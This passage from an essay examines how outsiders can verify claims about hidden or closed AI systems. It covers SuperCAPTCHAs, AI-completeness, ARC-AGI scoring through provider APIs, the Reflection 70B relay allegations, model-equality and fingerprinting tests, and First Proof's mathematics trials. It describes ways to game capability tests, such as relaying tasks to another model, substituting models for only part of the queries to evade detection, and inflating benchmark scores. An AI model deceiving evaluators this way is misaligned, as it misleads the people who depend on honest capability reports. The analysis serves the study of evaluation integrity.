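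### Defining AI-completeness

Yampolskiy's argument requires a problem whose solution would amount to human-level intelligence, because a specialized program can sometimes solve a problem that is hard for current programs. Researchers had been calling such problems AI-complete since the 1980s, usually without defining the term. They modeled it on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all.

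In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) wanted to classify problems by how much of the work falls to a person and how much to a machine. They added a person to the standard mathematical model of a computer. The person acts as an oracle, which in complexity theory is an imaginary component that answers a certain kind of question on request. In the simplest version, the person answers certain yes-or-no questions in constant time. Refined versions give the person more time for longer questions, a probability p of being right, or a reward, because people do better when paid.

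Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, builds on this idea. His Human Oracle can do anything that any human mind can do. An AI problem is one that the Human Oracle can solve. His main definitions are:

- **AI-complete:** a problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm converts every AI problem into it.
- **AI-hard:** a problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem can be reduced to it. People need not be able to solve it.
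- **AI-easy:** a problem is AI-easy if a computer with an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

He then argues that the Turing test is AI-complete. Any problem that people can solve has an input and an output, so the interrogator can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. A machine that always passed would therefore solve every such problem. He reduces the Turing test to answering questions in general, and reduces question answering to understanding speech, since existing software can read a written question aloud. He excludes chess because the starting position on a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question.

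### Whether "AI-complete" is a mathematical result

A few years earlier, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had discussed the idea on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, called it worthwhile but said that nobody had proved any problem to be AI-complete. He suggested one candidate, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, which no algorithm can do for every sentence. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that this problem looks AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if people can compute things that computers cannot.

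Yampolskiy's later argument has the form of a proof, but its central term, what people can solve, is a fact about human beings and has no mathematical definition. Read strictly, the definitions would make even noughts and crosses AI-complete. People can take in only questions of limited length, so the set of possible questions is finite, and there is a program that holds all the answers in a table, like Block's conversation machine. The definition of polynomial time doesn't limit the size of a fixed table. Such a program can convert any human-solvable problem into almost any other by looking up the answer and picking an instance of the second problem that has the same answer. Excluding such programs would require a limit on their size, which the definitions don't include.

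The argument about the Turing test also uses two different standards. The Human Oracle combines the abilities of all human minds, so an interrogator might ask a question that only a few mathematicians can answer. But a machine can pass as an ordinary person by replying that it has no idea, as most people would.

Image description, the problem in Yampolskiy's main example, has even weaker support. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy lists image understanding among problems that nobody has explicitly shown to be AI-complete, although he considers them strong candidates. One could try to supply the missing argument by turning any question into an image-description task, photographing a page with the question on it and asking the system to explain the image. But random photographs rarely contain such questions, so a system could correctly describe millions of photographs of dogs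 and streets without being able to answer a difficult question printed on a page. Under Bellare and Goldreich's definition of ability, its success would show ability only on photographs like those.

Writing a program that simulates human intelligence doesn't fit the definition of AI-complete either. Yampolskiy notes that this task is currently too hard for people, so it is not known to be an AI problem in his sense.

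Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, proposed a looser definition in the same mailing-list discussion. A problem is AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that requires intelligence. His candidates were writing great novels and producing first-rate original mathematics. He doubted that Go belonged on the list, although the best Go programs were still very weak. This definition avoids the difficulties with polynomial time, and it fits modern AI better, because developers have used much the same training methods for models that translate, write programs and describe images. But it is of little use for a hidden system, because the verifier sees only the answers, not the methods, and a secretive inventor may have used methods that work for only one kind of problem.

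### Passing without general intelligence

There are at least three ways to pass a SuperCAPTCHA without building a system that can solve AI-complete problems, although Yampolskiy concludes that building such a system, which would be an AGI, is the only way to break the test.

One is a narrow program. The community judges a problem to be hard based on the programs it knows about, but a secretive inventor claims to be ahead of everyone else. An inventor who passes may therefore have built only an excellent image describer. Specialized programs can beat general ones even on tests of general skills. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that small models trained on CAPTCHAs solved more of them, in fewer steps, than general-purpose agents did.

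The prover might also prepare answers in advance. Von Ahn and colleagues do not allow a CAPTCHA to depend on a secret database. Their example is a test that asks whether a paragraph makes sense and takes its sensible paragraphs from a secret book. Anyone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI. A verifier who needs 100 billion images would probably have to take many of them from public collections, where some would already have captions, and the prover could have spent years describing the rest. In the book-writing version, the prover could submit an unpublished manuscript by a human author unless the verifier chose the subject. The verifier therefore needs an enormous amount of fresh test data. Yampolskiy suggests that the inventor might let the system design SuperCAPTCHAs itself, but this would make the problem worse, because a prover who sets the questions can choose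 ones it has already answered.

The third way is to relay the images to someone else's model. Yampolskiy knew about relays to people. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* describes businesses that hire cheap workers to solve CAPTCHAs, and a cheque-cashing machine that sends customers' photographs to human staff for comparison. The size of the SuperCAPTCHA is meant to exclude such arrangements. He had little reason to consider a relay to a machine, because in 2012 nobody sold access to a model that could describe arbitrary photographs well. Today anyone can pay for one. A prover who does so really has access to the model, and the title of Yampolskiy's paper mentions only access, but the inventor wanted credit for building something. A short deadline doesn't help, because a rented model can answer as quickly as one the prover owns. The full-sized test might exclude a relay, since a provider is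 unlikely to let one customer submit 833 million images a second, but a practical test of a few hundred or even 200,000 images would not.

These models also make it unclear what passing the test would show. If a model on sale today described the images as well as people do, anyone who accepts Yampolskiy's premise that image description is AI-complete would have to call it an AGI. Someone who doesn't think it is one would reject the premise. The test can't settle this disagreement because it assumes the premise is true. The same problem arises with machine translation, which Yampolskiy listed as likely AI-complete and which language models now do routinely.

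A pass in 2012 would have been better evidence than one in 2026. Von Ahn and colleagues observe that a new program cannot affect a test that finished before the program existed. The models of 2026 therefore would not undermine a dated result from 2012, although a secret narrow program could still have produced it.

### How CAPTCHAs have fared

With ordinary CAPTCHAs, agreement that a problem is hard for AI has tended not to last long. By the time von Ahn and colleagues published their definitions, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo!'s distorted-word test about 80% of the time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks later read distorted text better than people could. Websites then asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs, and when image-recognition models could do that too, some switched to small logic puzzles.

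Logic puzzles remained difficult for AI for longer. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which the best AI agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of web CAPTCHAs, far below the human rate. Liu and colleagues report that newer models have largely closed this gap on some types of puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every instance of "Select Animal", and models solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo", in which the player swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. An agent can break Bingo into small steps and check each one. It can take a screenshot, write out the grid, try the possible swaps and click on two cells.

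In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten types of CAPTCHA and tested eight models on them. The models operated a simulated web page, and the table shows the percentage of puzzles they solved on pages without distracting content.

| Model | Distorted text | Clicking icons in order | Average of ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 28.3% | 73.8% |
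| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 25.3% | 70.0% |
| Grok 4 | 97.8% | 32.5% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 22.3% | 35.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 82.5% | 0% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5V | 42.3% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 55.8% | 0% | 9.4% |

Reading distorted text, the hard problem CAPTCHAs originally used, no longer distinguishes the leading models from people or from one another. Results on other types of CAPTCHA varied widely. Scores fell when Song and colleagues added clutter to the page, and fell further when they also required a plausible record of clicks and movements.

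People can still design puzzles that machines fail. Liu and colleagues created 27 new types, and people solved nearly all the puzzles while leading agents solved fewer than 10% on the first attempt. The agents' scores are low partly by design, because the team tested candidate puzzles on models and kept those the models did poorly on. The scores also come from models of late 2025 and early 2026, and machines soon learned to solve earlier CAPTCHAs.

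The failures suggest that such puzzles would make a poor test of general intelligence. In one jigsaw-like puzzle, an agent looked at the right part of the page but never dragged the piece into place before pressing submit. Across the new puzzles, the amount of reasoning an agent did had almost no relation to its success. The agents lacked reliable control of a web page. Passing a SuperCAPTCHA made of these puzzles would show that the prover had solved that problem, but not that it had built a human-level mind.

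### What the answers give away

Yampolskiy's method isn't zero-knowledge in the technical sense, although he calls it a zero-knowledge proof of access. In summarizing Blum's work, he writes that any single piece of a proof must reveal nothing about the proof. Every piece of a SuperCAPTCHA solution, however, is a real sample of the hidden system's work.

The formal definition also requires that the verifier be able to simulate the conversation by itself, which it could not do here. It would need an efficient program that describes random images as well as the hidden system does, and if it had one, the task would be easy and a pass would prove nothing. The answers count as evidence because the verifier cannot produce them, but that also means they give the verifier something new. Yung's factoring test avoids this problem because the prover can show that it knows the factors without revealing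 them. There is no similar method for showing a human grader that a description is good without letting the grader read it.

Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that even partial solutions and attempts to cheat would produce useful labels for large sets of images. For the inventor, the value of the answers is a drawback, because others could use them to train a copy of the system. AI developers routinely train one model on the answers of another, a method called distillation that requires no access to the original model's weights. A copy may fall short of the original, especially on questions unlike those in its training data, but it can acquire much of the ability shown in the answers. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their systems' answers, but an anonymous inventor would find such a rule difficult to enforce.

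*CaptchaMind* introduces a set of 16,000 labelled puzzles for training models to solve CAPTCHAs. A SuperCAPTCHA of 100 billion images would provide about six million times as many examples. The system's mistakes may also hint at its training data, and its speed may hint at the hardware it runs on.

The inventor could limit the loss with a commitment, publishing one hash that covers all the descriptions instead of sending the descriptions themselves. The hash would be built as a tree, so that the inventor could open any single description without revealing the others. After seeing the hash, the graders would choose 300 images, and the inventor would reveal those 300 descriptions, each with 37 further hashes that tie it to the published one. Rivals would then get 300 examples instead of 100 billion. For some tasks, though, even one answer would reveal too much. If the task were to write a program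 that simulates human intelligence, any solution a grader asked to see would be a working AGI.

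## Scoring a closed model through its interface

Outsiders usually test a closed model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send questions to a company's servers and receive answers. The verifier chooses the questions and marks the answers, but the company runs the model. A test typically has a few hundred questions, far fewer than the billions Yampolskiy wanted. It is therefore informative only if the questions are new to the model and the company is running the model it names.

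### ARC Prize's arrangement

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

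ARC Prize divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. It tests closed models on the semi-private set, which it holds itself. Its open-source software sends each task to the provider's API and collects the answer, so the provider's computers receive every task. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data. It also leaves web search off, because a model's searches could leak the tasks. But it can't inspect the provider's servers, and it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

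ARC Prize keeps a private set because of this exposure. Entrants in its competition submit programs that run on the contest platform Kaggle, so the tasks don't have to be sent to them. A company that won't hand over its weights can't enter on those terms. ARC Prize scores commercial models on semi-private tasks to keep the private ones from leaking, according to its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each of the two sets has 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

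ARC Prize also guards against leaks by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year and by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. A model that has seen the public tasks should do better on them than on equally difficult tasks it has not seen, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. The comparison is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The comparison is also useless for a model that scores close to 100% on both sets.

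ARC Prize has no technical safeguard against a provider that relays the tasks to people or to another company's model, so it relies on choosing whom to test. To qualify for its verified leaderboard, a commercial API must earn more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize expects paying customers to push a provider towards models that do well on more than one benchmark. It rarely verifies submissions that require sending tasks to an API it does not trust. Yampolskiy's anonymous inventor would have to publish the whole system to get a verified score. A large company can have an unreleased model tested, and ARC Prize publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release.

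### How quickly the tasks fell

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI tasks in 2019. At the end of 2024, the best documented program on ARC Prize's leaderboard for commercial models solved 53.6% of the semi-private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76%, at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. The o3 that OpenAI later sold scored 53% at its medium setting. The 88% was evidence about a system that OpenAI had, but a poor guide to how well the released model would perform.

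ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. That December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When it came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 of its games, but every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In ARC Prize's revised figures, the best launch score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

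| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
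| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, solves nearly all of the first set but almost none of the third. Although all three sets are supposed to measure general reasoning, this gap makes a high score on one weak evidence about the others, as one would expect from Bellare and Goldreich's definition of ability.

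The ARC-AGI-3 percentages are not shares of games solved. As The Decoder explains, each level's score depends on how many actions the model needed compared with a person:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that completes a level in 100 actions scores 1% for that level if the person it is compared with took 10. At launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

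### The effect of the harness

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, manages its memory and collects its answers. A change of harness accounted for much of the rise to nearly 100% in September.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings in its API, one to keep the reasoning from turn to turn and another, called compaction, to summarize old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

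Chollet accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

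A good reason to exclude harnesses made for the test is that the people who write them can supply the strategy, as happened in an experiment with Duke University that The Decoder describes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features, here the two that OpenAI recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores below for different amounts of reasoning.

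| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

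TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That seems too strong, because customers can turn on the same settings. The 99.9% fairly describes what someone can get by using OpenAI's API as intended, and the 62.7% is better for comparing companies.

But the Provider Adapter gives the verifier less to inspect. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra carries from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden, so ARC Prize cannot see part of what the model uses to play.

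### Whether Astra's score shows general intelligence

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of AGI based on the score.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result. It never treated the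 games as AI-complete, which Yampolskiy's test requires.

Within those limits, the evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games is strong. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's recordings show it writing short notes on each game's rules and using those notes to plan its moves.

A leak remains possible in principle, because ARC Prize had sent the semi-private games to OpenAI's servers when it tested earlier models. The Standard harness results count against this explanation. A model that had memorized solutions would benefit less from keeping its reasoning between turns, yet Astra's best score was 37 percentage points lower without that feature.

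### Reflection 70B

Few people doubted that OpenAI's own model was answering ARC Prize's tests, but the main dispute about Reflection 70B, in September 2024, was whether the model answering was really the developer's own. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small American company OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September as the best open-source model in the world. It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on artificial examples from Glaive AI, a start-up run by Sahil Chaudhary. The examples were meant to teach the model to notice and correct mistakes in its reasoning before it answered.

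The table shows the scores that Shumer announced and those that Chaudhary published four weeks later, after running the tests again.

| Benchmark | Announced in September | Chaudhary's rerun in October |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
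| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

One of the announced scores, on GSM8K, looked wrong from the start. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Scale AI, said that more than 1% of the benchmark's official answers were probably mistaken, so a model that reasoned correctly should not score above 99%.

Shumer had released the weights, but other people couldn't reproduce his results with them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that the released model did worse than the Llama model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got much better results there, though not as good as the announced ones. It said it couldn't verify what it was testing.

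Users on Reddit and X then accused the developers of relaying questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the model behind the API sometimes said Anthropic had made it, and that the word "Claude" disappeared from its replies, as if a filter were removing it. Some also compared tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. Different companies' models divide the same word differently, so if a user asks for a long, rare word and limits the reply to a few tokens, where the word breaks off is a clue to whose model is replying. These users said the breaks matched Claude's tokens and not Llama's.

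Shumer apologized on 10 September for getting ahead of himself and said he had acted on the information he had at the time. In his account of 2 October, Chaudhary denied that the API had ever used Claude or filtered words. He said the team had rushed the release without checking the uploaded model properly, and blamed a bug in the scoring code for the inflated results on MATH and GSM8K. He released weights, training data and code so that others could repeat his tests.

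Users' reports that the model called itself Claude are weak evidence, because models often misstate who made them, especially if their training data contains another model's replies. The token breaks are stronger evidence, because training a Llama model on Claude's replies doesn't change how it divides text. But they also come from users' reports, and nobody can query that API any more. Chaudhary's rerun is evidence that a model with roughly those scores existed in October, but it doesn't show which model answered the testers in September. A hash of the weights, published before the tests, would have let others check whether the October model was the same one, but not whether the API was running it.

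### Testing which model is answering

Researchers have since turned such detective work into statistical tests. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models were running the models Meta had released. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its replies to the same prompt vary. The verifier therefore collects several replies to each prompt from the API and several from a reference copy of the model that the verifier runs, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

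The test that worked best measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they match. Let s(A, A) be the average similarity of two replies from the API, s(B, B) that of two replies from the reference copy, and s(A, B) that of one reply from each. The verifier computes

s(A, A) + s(B, B) − 2 × s(A, B).

If the two models are the same, this value averages zero. Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a coin toss, and the reference copy answers "heads" 50% of the time and the API 70%. Two replies from the API then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two replies from the reference copy match with probability 0.5, and so does one reply from each, so the value is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. In a small sample, this could be due to chance. To check, the verifier can pool all the replies, split them randomly into two groups many times, and count how often the random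 groups differ at least as much as the real ones did.

Gao and colleagues altered the models, for example by storing the weights less precisely or training them further. With an average of ten replies per prompt (250 queries for a set of 25 prompts), the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting these changes. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those produced with Meta's weights. Such a difference doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the model to save money.

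A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by substituting another model for only some queries. If it does this for a tenth of queries, the statistic falls to about a hundredth of its value, and the verifier needs roughly a hundred times as many replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested random substitution and other evasions and found that text-only tests often missed them. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words did better, but many APIs don't reveal those probabilities.

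A provider could also recognize a test and answer it with the correct model. Sending the same prompt ten times is an obvious sign of a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one API reply per prompt, so the verifier can send prompts that look like ordinary use. The verifier generates many replies to each prompt with the reference copy, scores all the replies, and ranks the API's reply among them. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so landing near the top or bottom too often shows that they differ.

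*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identifies a model from a list of known ones instead of testing for an exact match. It distinguished 42 language model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this kind of fingerprinting to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and about 46% of the tests failed to confirm the advertised model.

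All these methods need a reference, either a copy of the model or samples of its replies, and the owner of a secret model has provided neither. An outsider can compare the API with every model on the market, and a close match would be good evidence that the provider is relaying questions to an existing model. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model is new. The test of Gao and colleagues is sensitive to small changes, so a provider that relays questions to someone else's model could change the replies just by adding style instructions. Fingerprints may survive such instructions, but they can identify only models already in the comparison, and the provider might be relaying questions to a private model or to people.

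An outsider without a reference can check whether the system stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with its earlier behaviour. Its method repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities, and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. This could show that the model a customer uses in November is the one ARC Prize tested in September, though not whose model it is. The comparison requires that the API reveals the probabilities and that someone had started recording them by September.

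## Mathematical proofs from unreleased models

A verifier who tests a model through an API has to trust that the provider's servers are running the model it names. Mathematical proofs partly avoid this problem, because anyone who knows the field can check one without knowing who or what wrote it. A company can therefore keep an unreleased model on its own computers and publish only the proofs. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so verifiers can set problems they couldn't solve themselves. The proofs reveal almost nothing about the model's weights, and Blum's zero-knowledge protocol would in principle let the company show that it has a proof without publishing it.

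A correct proof shows that the theorem is true and that the company has a proof, but not that a model found it. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, objected at once. His website listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing work that he had missed.

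### The first batch of First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof by publishing ten problems from their own research. They had solved each problem in about five pages or less but had not published the solutions. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they posted their solutions in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February, about a week later. This was a commitment by the verifier, and it gave evidence that the organisers already had answers without revealing them to solvers.

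Before publishing the problems, the organisers tested them on two leading public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;* identifies them as problems 9 and 10. It adds that one of the solutions was almost identical to an existing proof, so even an unpublished problem can closely resemble one already in the literature.

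Anyone could enter with any system, and OpenAI used a model that it was still training. On 14 February, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. Public models had already solved problems 9 and 10, so only the proofs of problems 4, 5 and 6 were evidence that the unreleased model was better.

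### How much the people at OpenAI contributed

First Proof's rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI said it had run the model with limited human supervision, and described what its staff did:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
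- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check it and improve the formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

It is unclear whether this broke the rule. Telling a model to retry its own strategy adds no new mathematics, but recognizing which strategy is worth another week of work is a large part of a mathematician's skill. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organizers, asked where human thinking ends and the machine's begins when a person guides the model.

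The attempts also came from successive versions of a model that was still being trained. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the model solved problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as its training continued. It solved problem 6 and then, two days later, problem 4. The five proofs are therefore evidence about a series of models and the people who supervised them.

OpenAI acknowledged that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation, and said that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. If so, five correct proofs after a week don't rule out that the prover hired such a department. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but a verifier has only OpenAI's account of how it obtained the proofs.

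### Running the test in the organisers' own containers

First Proof did not grade the first batch or check how participants had used their systems. For the second batch, in June, it ran the systems itself. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems that they had solved in at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no data.
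2. The authors tried the candidates on several public models under those terms, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers discarded two problems because the models turned up results in the literature that nearly solved them. The models solved none of the ten problems that First Proof went on to use.
3. Each entrant supplied a complete program that would read the ten problems and return solutions within 24 hours, without further interaction.
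4. First Proof ran each program in a container, an isolated software environment, on a freshly started cloud server. Nobody but its own operator could connect to the server from outside.
5. Thirty referees graded the solutions, which carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' real ones. Every solution had at least two referees.

The organisers call the autonomy of the systems in this batch "near-guaranteed", whereas the autonomy of those in the first batch was "not verified". The remaining doubt is probably about the API. The programs had to send the problems to the companies that host the models, and entrants supplied any API keys their programs needed, so a company that entered its own model might have recognized the queries. But to cheat, it would have needed experts who could solve research problems in many fields within a day.

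The rules that provided this assurance also excluded secret models. A program could call only models that the public could use on 28 May, and entrants had to let First Proof publish their code and logs. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent. The model that OpenAI used in February would also have been ineligible. Excluding secret models makes sense for Abouzaid and colleagues' purpose, which was to inform people about systems available to them. But it means that the owner of a secret model cannot offer the same assurance, although sealed hardware might eventually allow organisers to run such a model without seeing it.

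ARC Prize made the opposite choice, admitting unreleased models but giving up control over the provider's servers.

### Results of the second and third batches

First Proof tested four systems in June. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams entered three harnesses that call public models. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. The best attempts at two others needed major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry.

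One system solved problem 5, about equations with random terms, by a method that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Problem 2 was a less persuasive test of originality because its author had already published a proof of a similar result, and all three systems that solved it translated that proof to the new setting. Several solutions copied his wording and even his labels without citing him. Referees also complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in detail but skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the result they needed.

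The organisers had first removed problems that public models could answer by looking up known results, so the ten problems were not a random sample of research mathematics. A score of seven out of ten measures performance on problems that slightly weaker models had failed to solve in half an hour.

First Proof published results for a third batch on 14 October. The table compares the three.

| | First batch (February) | Second batch (June) | Third batch (October) |
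|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Unreleased models | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 | 10 |

First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, solved nine for $1,888. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil called several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its score can't be attributed to any one of them. An entry based on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors on every problem.

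In August, OpenAI announced mathematical results from an internal version of Astra that outsiders could not test. Two months later, First Proof tested the released model on ten new problems, with one attempt at each and no human help. Astra's score of seven is some evidence that the internal version was also good at mathematics, though the two versions may differ.

### What a proof checker certifies

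Thirty referees can grade a few dozen proofs in two days, but not many hundreds. Companies have therefore begun to publish formal proofs that a computer can check. These are usually written in Lean, a language in which an author writes out the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects any that doesn't. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, and Lean reports the gap. Quartz (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean files for ten results it announced in August contained no such gaps.

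Lean comes close to the soundness that Goldwasser and colleagues wanted, because the verifier has to trust only the kernel and the basic axioms.

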